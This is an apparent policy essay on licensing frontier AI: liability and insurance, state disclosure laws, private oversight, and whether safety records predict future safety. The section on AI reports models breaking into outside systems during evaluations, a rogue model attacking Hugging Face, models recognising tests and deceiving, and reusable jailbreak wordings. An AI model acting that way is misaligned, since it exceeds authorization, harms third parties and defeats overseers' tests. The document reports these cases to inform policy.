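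Licensing would also be hard to enforce. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that a malicious developer would not apply for a license. The government would have to monitor data centers for large training runs, and as training became cheaper, it would have to monitor more and smaller data centers. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition program to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, one of the best open models of early 2023, used 384 chips for 60 days, which would cost about $800,000 at the lowest cloud price Kapoor and Narayanan cite, $1.44 per chip-hour.

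Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would cause a delay of a few years at most. That delay could still be valuable, as Project Glasswing's few months were. The falling prices also apply to matching an old capability. Reaching a new one first is still so expensive that only a handful of companies can try, and a license for frontier models would be aimed at them. Kapoor and Narayanan have not softened their view. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay, argued that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to stop AI from spreading.

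### Power for the companies that get in

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he bases his objection on his experience running what may be the largest federal licensing program, with more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally got their licenses on the understanding that they would serve the public with diverse voices and fair coverage, but over the years the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop those conditions. Wheeler says the right to use the airwaves gave companies economic power, which they turned into political power and used for their own benefit.

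The comparison with radio licensing is imperfect because the FCC has to exclude people, since two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place. An AI regulator could license every company that met its standard, much as states license every competent driver. Licensing would still shut out companies that couldn't afford to apply. Economists have measured how much licensing has reduced competition in other industries.

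Kapoor and Narayanan expected licensing to worsen the risks of having a few companies make all the best models. If thousands of apps run on one model, a security flaw in it affects them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same program, someone it rejects may not get an interview anywhere. The companies would also have great influence over which opinions people encounter, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. Some of this was already happening in 2023 without licenses.

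The argument that licensing would hand the market to a few companies is hard to reconcile with the argument that nobody can stop unlicensed developers. Opponents can answer that honest start-ups would obey the law and give up, while criminals and foreign developers would carry on. That fear is reasonable, though the law would still make it harder for criminals to raise money, rent chips and hire staff.

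OpenAI's call for licensing in 2023 made it seem that licensing would benefit established companies, but Sam Altman later changed his position, which suggests that such companies don't always see it as a benefit.

Wheeler supports regulating AI companies. He called Altman's 2023 plan "two-thirds of the right idea" because it included safety standards and a new agency to enforce them, and he would apply the standards to everyone. His model is the FCC's limit on radio signals from electrical devices, which applied even to the Tickle Me Elmo toy. The toy could work in any way that didn't cause interference. But manufacturers have to show that such devices comply before selling them, so the toy is closer to an example of product approval than Wheeler suggests. He was still calling for public rules in 2026, complaining in *The empty national AI policy framework* that the Trump administration's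 plan failed to settle whether companies or democratic institutions would make the rules for AI.

### Outsiders who find and fix flaws

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) that strict licensing would probably fail and would concentrate power. He argued that society is safer when many people can study a powerful technology and use it to defend themselves. Guha and colleagues cite him for the point that openness has helped people find and repair security flaws. Howard made a similar argument in June 2024, when he urged lawmakers to regulate the deployment of AI systems and leave developers free to release models.

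A recent incident supports him. According to *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reportedly used an open-weight model on its own computers to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model. A defender with its own copy doesn't have to wait for a company to approve its account, and no supplier can cut it off during an attack. Public Citizen concludes that voluntary safety promises are no substitute for government regulation. Both lessons seem right, because an open model helped the defender and the company that developed the attacking model had needed no license to do so.

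The argument that licensing would hinder independent research is stronger for some licenses than for others. A rule about who may possess a model would keep most independent researchers away from it. A rule that a developer must test its model before selling it would affect them less, and the regulator could even require researcher access as a condition of the license. Licenses to develop models would restrict outside research the most.

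### The same model, put to different uses

The same AI model may summarize reports in an insurance office and recommend drug doses in a hospital. Opponents of licensing conclude that governments should regulate the hospital's use of the model. The medical regulator would decide what evidence a dosing program needs, the banking regulator would do the same for loans, and existing laws against fraud and discrimination would apply whether or not the offender used AI. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in these industries matters as much as managing it in frontier models.

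Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, adds a practical reason not to license AI. He thinks a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders, and that this is already happening. But frontier developers are spread around the world, which weakens the usual tools of regulation.

Guha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and got worrying answers. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. They suggest that controls on laboratories and materials, which an attacker would still need, might do more good than controls on AI. They also note that people feared in 2010 that amateur biologists would soon make deadly germs at home, which did not happen.

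Their comparison is evidence about the chatbots of 2023. Models have since become much better at science and at long tasks, and a model that helps a novice through months of failed experiments gives help that an encyclopedia doesn't. Guarding laboratories and materials is good advice either way, and a government can do that while also licensing models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating uses of AI can be as burdensome as regulating models, and often much more so, because the paperwork falls on everyone who uses AI instead of on a few developers. Regulating uses can also involve licenses, like the FDA's for medical devices. Someone who wants to regulate only uses therefore opposes a general license for AI but may be content with a strict one for hospitals. *Certified Safe* objects that rules for particular uses don't cover theft or in-house use.

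### Paying for the harm

Under liability law, someone who suffers harm can sue, and a court decides whether the developer or operator was careless or sold a defective product. Officials don't have to predict what a model will do. Companies that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them, and they know their own systems better than a regulator does.

Supporters of licensing reply that a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and wants to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million. But the victims can collect at most $10 billion, so the developer's expected liability is only 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million.

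Now suppose an extra safeguard would cost $100 million and halve the risk. It would reduce the expected harm by $250 million, so the public would want the developer to buy it, but it would reduce the developer's expected bill by only $5 million. A developer that considered only its legal costs would release the model without the safeguard.

The usual answer is compulsory insurance. If the developer had to insure against the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $500 million, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. Spending $100 million on the safeguard would cut that premium by $250 million, and the insurer would have good reason to check that the safeguard worked.

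Compulsory insurance works only if an insurer can pay a $500 billion claim and can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100 risk. Insurers normally estimate risks from past losses, and there have been no AI disasters on this scale. If no insurer offered a policy, the requirement would amount to a ban. If two or three did, they would in effect decide which models the public could use, which is close to licensing by private companies.

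The American nuclear industry has dealt with this problem under the Price-Anderson Act since 1957. Each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators would contribute to a shared fund, for a total of around $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount. Nuclear operators also need licenses, so the insurance supplements licensing rather than replacing it.

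The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another solution in 2024, in which courts could award extra damages after smaller accidents that might easily have been catastrophes. Suppose the fault in the example also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident. If the court then added $5 billion to the damages, the developer could afford to pay, and the expected penalty would be 0.1 × $5 billion, or $500 million, which matches the expected harm. The method depends on small accidents happening before large ones, so it would do little about a model that caused no accidents until someone used it to start a pandemic.

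### Disclosure laws in three states

Disclosure rules let the company decide whether to release a model but require it to explain itself publicly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers publish their safety cases, without needing a regulator's approval, so that scientists and the public can look for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor called for regular transparency reports from AI companies in June 2023, two weeks after their article against licensing. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) favors incident reports, which add evidence about what goes wrong after release, together with outside audits that the government supervises.

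Several of them later worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which developed an approach called "trust but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned it after vetoing SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law that followed as a pared-down successor to SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

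| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in 2027 | Signed on July 6, 2026 |
| Whom it covers | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
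| What they must disclose | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | A safety framework and serious incidents |
| Main addition | Protection for employees who report dangers | A state office to oversee developers | A yearly audit by an independent third party |

In California, a large developer must write and follow its own framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, when it reviews its precautions, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). It normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

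None of the three states requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. A developer could find a serious danger, publish an honest account of its assessment and release the model anyway. The laws also don't cover most ordinary harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a hospital program that harmed 20 patients would fall outside the definition. The hospital has no duties under California's law.

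California's penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether companies keep their promises. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough."

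Illinois addressed part of this problem by making AI companies submit their safety practices to an independent audit, which no other American jurisdiction does (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). An audit can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but it helps less when the framework is too weak, unless the auditor can judge the framework as well.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, assessed what California still had to do a year after SB 53 passed. Dangers that were hypothetical when lawmakers debated the bill had become real. For example, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had broken into outside databases. The report still defends the law, arguing that rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people unprotected. To avoid both, California first requires companies to produce evidence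 on which to base later rules.

The report also lists unfinished work. The state needs more people who can evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that improves itself without human help. Officials still have to settle basic questions, such as which companies the law should cover and how much detail a framework needs. One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, both of which the law regulates.

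John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency is easier to defend as a starting point than as a final policy. If companies' disclosures show that a model is too dangerous to release, California will need a legal way to act, which SB 53 doesn't provide.

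### Private overseers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, offers developers legal protection in exchange for oversight:

1. The government authorizes private bodies to set safety standards and check that developers meet them.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these bodies, which certifies it if it meets a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands.
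3. While certified, the developer is protected from tort suits, which are civil claims for injury or loss, over its customers' misuse of its models.
4. The government supervises the private bodies and can withdraw its authorization from one that overlooks violations.

Ball proposes certification, and a developer without it would remain exposed to lawsuits. He thinks government agencies adapt too slowly for AI, and he wants several private bodies to compete so that people can find out which methods of oversight work. He doesn't expect complete control over AI development and aims for "a modicum of order".

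Competition could also lower standards. Developers would prefer the cheapest and least demanding body, so the plan relies on the government to notice when a certificate becomes too easy to get. That requires some of the expertise that opponents say the government lacks, though supervising a few private bodies takes fewer experts than examining every model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* rejects the exchange itself, arguing that obeying federal rules should not protect a company from claims under state law. The example of the $500 billion disaster suggests that this objection is strongest for smaller harms that a developer could afford to pay for, such as fraud. If the disaster came from a customer's misuse, Ball's plan would reduce the developer's expected bill from $10 million to nothing, but $10 million was already too little to change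 its behavior. For smaller harms, the threat of a lawsuit does influence a developer, so the private body would have to give it an equally good reason to be careful.

Ball now works at OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also includes private verification but would make some of it compulsory. As the Foundation for American Innovation explains, an approved private body would judge whether the largest developers' safety practices were adequate, while somewhat smaller developers would need only an auditor to confirm that they followed their own frameworks. Google also favors private oversight. Its president of global affairs, Walker (2026), proposes that an industry-backed organization under federal supervision set standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits.

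These plans, like OpenAI's proposed evaluation gates, amount to licensing unless developers can release models that fail the assessment. That freedom keeps a bad examiner from blocking a good model, but it also lets a reckless company ignore the result.

Opponents of licensing would let all three power grid applicants compete without an AI license, as long as whoever ran the control room met the same reliability rules as any other grid operator and paid for the blackouts they caused.

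## Does operating experience predict safety?

Opponents of licensing would let a start-up compete to run the power grid on its first day, while supporters of experience thresholds would make it wait. Who is right depends on how well a safe record predicts future safety. A long record is strong evidence about the risk of common accidents, but unless something else supports it, it is almost no evidence about the risk of the rare disasters that make people want licenses.

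### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a machine has the same small chance p of failing each time it runs, and that one run doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a bad machine can be lucky, so statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean run of that length became a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death could still have a true death rate of 1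 in 100.

3/n is a cautious upper limit rather than a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions can backfire, and recommends combining the record with everything else that is known. An engineer who has taken a machine apart should reach a different conclusion from a stranger who has only watched it run, even if both have seen the same number of runs. A regulator therefore has good reason to examine a system's design and test results as well as its record.

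Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, written for RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by the human death rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than human drivers'. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

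A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of finishing without one. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

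Rarer events take more operating experience to assess. Suppose a power grid regulator will tolerate one AI disaster in 10,000 years of operation. To show that the AI met this standard, its operators would need a combined 30,000 years without a disaster. Five disaster-free years at one control room would rule out only rates higher than one disaster every 20 months.

A five-year record also barely distinguishes good operators from bad ones. An operator that would cause a disaster once in 100 years on average is a hundred times more dangerous than this regulator allows. It still has a 95% chance of getting through five years without a disaster, compared with 99.95% for an operator that meets the standard.

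### Waymo's 271 million miles

In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that the most autonomous miles any developer had logged was about 1.3 million. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It publishes its crash rates in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta alongside those of human drivers in the same places.

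| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about 3 serious crashes, 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller but still large difference, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent* (2026). Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

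Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes. Serious injuries are easier to study because they happen more often. Human drivers cause 0.21 per million miles, so by the rule of three, a company could show a lower rate with about 14 million miles free of serious injuries. The 50,000 miles that California requires in each phase of testing are far too few even for that. A company that completed a phase without injuring anyone would have ruled out only rates above 60 injury crashes per million miles, which is 16 times the human rate for injury crashes.

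The Waymo record is the best evidence so far that an AI system can earn trust by operating, but it covers only particular conditions. The comparison leaves out freeways, none of the cities gets much snow, and the cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Most of the figures also combine every version of Waymo's software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles between versions would leave too few for firm conclusions. Although Waymo has the best record in the industry, it tests each new version against set criteria and prepares a safety case before release, rather than relying on the old software's record. It uses the crash figures afterward to check that this process works.

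### Surgeons who operate more often

Mileage can show that one operator is safe, but an experience threshold depends on the broader claim that experienced operators are generally safer than inexperienced ones. The most thorough evidence on that claim comes from surgery.

*Hospital Volume and Surgical Mortality in the United States* (Birkmeyer et al., 2002) compared death rates at hospitals that did few operations of a given kind with rates at hospitals that did many. It covered about 2.5 million operations on patients with Medicare, the government's health insurance for older Americans, and adjusted for differences between patients. Busier hospitals had lower death rates for all 14 kinds of operation, but the size of the gap varied widely. For removal of part of the pancreas, 16.3% of patients died at hospitals that did fewer than one such operation a year, and 3.8% at those that did more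 than 16. For clearing a blocked artery in the neck, the rates were 1.7% at the hospitals that did the fewest and 1.5% at those that did the most.

Morche, Mathes and Pieper (2016) reviewed earlier systematic reviews and also found that surgeons who operate more often have better results for most of the procedures studied. But Birkmeyer's comparison was observational and patients were not assigned to hospitals at random. At least three things could therefore explain the gap, each with different implications for licensing.

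| Why busy hospitals might do better | What a regulator should do |
|---|---|
| Practice improves the staff | Require a minimum amount of practice, under supervision |
| Good surgeons attract more patients | Measure results directly, since a minimum would reward reputation |
| Large hospitals have better equipment and intensive care | Require the equipment and the care, whatever the hospital's size |

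Only the first explanation justifies making a newcomer wait. If good surgeons simply attract more patients, performing 50 operations won't improve a mediocre surgeon, and the wait will set a gifted beginner back a year.

Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania who worked at more than one hospital. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not significantly with the number done elsewhere. If busier surgeons had better results only because good surgeons attract more patients, each surgeon should have done about equally well everywhere. Practice seems to help, but much of its benefit depends on working with a particular team and its equipment. That would favor counting an AI operator's experience with one system in one setting, as aviation regulators do when they ask for a year's experience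 with a particular combination of airframe and engine.

Requiring hospitals to do a minimum number of operations can save lives even if practice isn't what makes busier hospitals safer. In the Netherlands, the number of hospitals doing the most common operation to remove part of the pancreas fell from 48 in 2004 to 30 in 2009, and the share of patients treated at hospitals that did at least 11 a year rose from 53% to 91%. De Wilde and colleagues (2012) found that the national death rate for the operation fell from 9.8% to 5.1% over the same period, though other improvements in care may have contributed. Moving patients to better hospitals helps regardless of why those hospitals are better, but only if good hospitals already exist. With a new kind of AI, there may be no experienced operators for a regulator to send people to.

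### 1,500 hours in the cockpit

The best-known flight-hour minimum in American aviation followed an accident in which a lack of hours wasn't the problem. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. When a warning signaled that the plane was about to stall, the captain pulled back on the controls, which made the stall worse. He had 3,379 hours of flying time, and the first officer had 2,244.

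Congress responded in 2010 by requiring first officers, like captains, to hold the highest grade of pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 flight hours. Until the FAA put this into effect in 2013, a first officer could fly for an airline with a certificate that took 250 hours. The rule would not have stopped either Colgan pilot from flying.

The 2010 Pilot Source Study compared the backgrounds of more than 2,000 newly hired pilots at six regional airlines with how well they did in airline training. Pilots with between 500 and 1,000 flight hours did better than those with more. Graduates of accredited flight programs and former flight instructors also did better. Many of the researchers came from universities that run such programs, and the study measured success in training, not safety in service. Still, it suggests that pilots may learn less about flying an airliner from 1,000 hours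 of towing banners on clear days than from a few hundred well-chosen hours. The FAA partly accepts this, and lets former military pilots qualify with 750 hours and graduates of approved degree programs with 1,000.

Supporters of the rule point out that American passenger airlines went nearly 16 years after the Colgan crash without another on that scale. But Congress ordered other changes in the same law, including new rules on pilot fatigue and better stall training. Fatal airline crashes were already so rare that the record since then can't show how much each change helped.

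Minimum-hour requirements appeal to legislators because anyone can check whether they have been met. But an AI operator could meet one through thousands of hours of routine work without learning how to handle a failure, much as pilots can build flight hours by towing banners.

### Learning from failed launches

Rocket launches fail often enough to compare what organizations learn from failure with what they learn from success. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai analyzed orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, testing separately how well an organization's past successes and past failures predicted the results of its later launches. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

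The space shuttle is an example of how little people can learn from a success. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged one of its booster rockets. The foam strike was a clear warning, but the mission went well, and NASA counted it as another success and continued flying. When Columbia launched three months later, foam struck its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts.

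Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) reproduced this mistake in experiments. They asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or succeeded only through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the plainly successful one. Regulators would be prone to the same error if they looked only at whether an operator had avoided accidents.

These findings make a clean record a questionable qualification. An organization that has failed, investigated and fixed the cause may be safer than one that has never failed, but a threshold of five years without an incident would favor the second. However, learning from failure is more acceptable when a company loses a few uncrewed rockets than when a chemical plant has an accident. The practical compromise is to collect reports of near misses and ask each applicant what it changed after them, which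 is close to what researchers on high-reliability organizations recommend.

### Experience that led people astray

Boeing, which built the 737 MAX, was one of the world's most experienced aircraft manufacturers and had been delivering 737s since 1967. The FAA had delegated much of the new version's certification to Boeing's own employees, as American law allows. The agency had too few specialists to check everything itself, and Boeing's long record made the arrangement look reasonable.

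Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down automatically, and made it depend on a single sensor at a time. The software could at first move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees during development. Key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two planes, which crashed and killed 346 people.

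Boeing's experience did harm in this case because it led to less scrutiny of the company. An experience threshold would not have prevented that. Boeing's long record with the 737 was no evidence about software that the earlier versions lacked. Similarly, before relaxing its checks on an established AI company, a regulator would need to know whether the company's record covers what has changed.

The US Army had operated Patriot missile batteries since the 1980s and fired them in the 1991 Gulf War. But the battery that shot down a British jet in March 2003, during the Iraq War, had a new crew, so the Army's experience did little to help the people operating it. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

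The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published an explanation in 2005. The batteries had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the invasion, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust it. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly. A hospital that has used a diagnostic program for years on patients with symptoms would face a similar change if it began screening healthy people with it, because most of the alarms would then be false.

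### What carries over to AI

AI developers already use their past records as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's experience with earlier models as one of four reasons for believing its recent ones are unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it hasn't detected. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. But Anthropic cautions that as models get larger, their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly, which would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

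Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review, though it made no redactions.

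If METR is right, Anthropic's record so far partly reflects models too weak to do great harm, and it becomes a weaker guide to safety as the models improve. The same may be happening with another risk, AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An AI developer's experience can go out of date within months, whereas an airline's experience with an engine stays relevant for as long as it flies that engine.

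OpenAI had been releasing leading models for years when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Experience didn't prevent OpenAI from training such a model, but it may have helped staff recognize the problem. A newcomer with weaker tests might have released it. This favors experienced developers if they are judged on their ability to find faults and their willingness to act on them.

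Even an honest developer may not know its own safety record. In a July 2026 security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project. When the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. How much of the improvement would carry over to real use is therefore unclear.

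Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security evaluations. A misconfiguration had given Claude internet access, although it had been told it had none. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January, which staff came across in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Until that summer, Anthropic's record would have shown none of these cases, even to its own staff.

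*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, describes another late discovery. For eleven months, the company did not notice a gap in how its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, covered chemical and biological weapons. The lack of a known attack in those months is weak evidence of safety, because it may only mean that no attacker found the gap.

The rule of three assumes that each trial is independent and has the same chance of failure, which is roughly true of engines but not at all true of attackers. Suppose a model has handled a billion requests without helping anyone make a weapon. The rule would put the chance of failure below 3 in a billion per request. But a person who learns a wording that defeats the safeguards can reuse and share it, so the chance of failure on that person's next request may be close to 100%.

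Copies of the same model cause a related problem even when nobody is attacking. If 1,000 hospitals use one model for a year, an error in it may affect all of them on the same day, so their experience doesn't amount to 1,000 independent trials. And if the developer retrains the model in June, only the months after June are evidence about the new version. The hospitals' experience of supervising AI would still have some value, since staff who have learned to question one model may be quicker to question the next.

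Experience is therefore most useful for judging the operator of an AI system that changes slowly and makes frequent, visible, accidental mistakes, and least useful for judging a frontier developer whose next model may be able to do things its last one couldn't.

### The data that would settle it

Nobody has yet compared the safety of experienced and inexperienced AI operators on the scale of Birkmeyer's work on hospitals. For frontier developers, the measurements needed for such a comparison hardly exist. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could verify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has just learned to game them.

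Operators in ordinary industries would be easier to study. Each would have to report its serious incidents and near misses, using shared definitions, along with which model and version it used, for what job and for how many hours. The hours matter as much as the incidents because, without them, a careful hospital that used a model heavily would look worse than one that barely used it.

Researchers could then compare new and experienced operators running the same model in similar settings. They could also follow each operator over time to see whether its results improved with practice, which would separate the effect of practice from the effects of reputation and equipment. To test how much experience carries over, they could measure how an experienced operator's incident rate changes when it switches to a new model. If the rate rises to a beginner's level, a license should require experience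 with the particular model, but if it barely changes, general experience is enough.

A regulator could learn more by randomly assigning new operators to a short or long period of supervision and comparing their results after supervision ends. This would directly test whether a longer minimum period improves safety. Operators might object to random assignment, but a fixed minimum chosen without such evidence is also a guess about how long they should wait.

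The study would have to be large. Suppose experienced hospitals have one serious AI incident per 1,000 months of operation, and inexperienced ones have two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 75 incidents in total, from roughly 24,500 months of operation in each group. A thousand hospitals in each group could provide this data in two years. If near misses were ten times as common as serious incidents, a hundred hospitals in each group would be enough, provided someone first showed that near misses predict serious incidents.

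Countries have thousands of hospitals but few grid control rooms, and only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Grid regulators would probably have to rely on evidence from simulators and other industries. No feasible amount of data would show whether experience predicts a lower risk of a disaster expected once in 10,000 years, so regulators would have to judge that risk from the system's design, its test results and how its operator handles smaller failures.

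## Does licensing improve safety or protect established firms?

A regulator who approves applicants based on their designs, tests and habits usually does so by issuing a license. About one in five American workers holds an occupational license, so economists can compare many cases. In the best-documented success, licensing midwives reduced deaths in childbirth. In several other occupations, researchers found that licensing came with higher prices and no clear gain in quality.

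### How a license can help or hurt

A license can make work safer by keeping out people who fail a test. It also gives license holders a reason to be careful, because they could lose the license. A surgeon who spent ten years qualifying, for example, won't lightly risk a suspension.

But licensing also reduces the number of people who may do the work, which raises prices. Some customers then go without, do the job themselves or hire someone cheaper and worse. License holders face less competition, which weakens their reason to do good work. The good and bad effects are hard to separate, because the extra income from keeping others out also gives license holders more to lose if their license is revoked. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) draws on surveys from 44 countries and finds that licensed workers earn 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed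 ones. That difference could reflect better work, scarcer workers or both.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves it. If a licensing rule adds $2 to the price of a haircut, no customer will lobby the legislature over it, but the barbers will, because the rule is worth thousands of dollars a year to each of them. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to Mancur Olson, who had explained why small groups organize more easily than large ones. Economists call the result regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

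People who lobby for a rule out of self-interest often have sincere allies. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) compares supporters of licensing to the Baptists who backed legal limits on alcohol for moral reasons and the bootleggers who backed them because they were good for business. A single AI company could support licensing for both kinds of reason, because it fears a catastrophe and because it would gain from a rule that its rivals can't meet.

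In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) studied laws covering more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020 to test whether states regulated jobs to protect customers, to shield practitioners from competition, or both. States were more likely to license jobs in which a mistake could seriously hurt a customer, and tended to regulate them earlier. But in nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the job rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of practitioners founding a state association. Regulation was also more likely where immigration had brought in more competitors. Lawmakers seem to have responded to both danger and lobbying, so evidence that an AI company supports licensing for selfish reasons doesn't show that the danger isn't real.

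The same history suggests that licensing laws are hard to undo. States seldom repealed them, and more than half of the weaker rules, those requiring certification or registration, later became licensing requirements. New York's registration requirement for AI developers could also become a licensing requirement.

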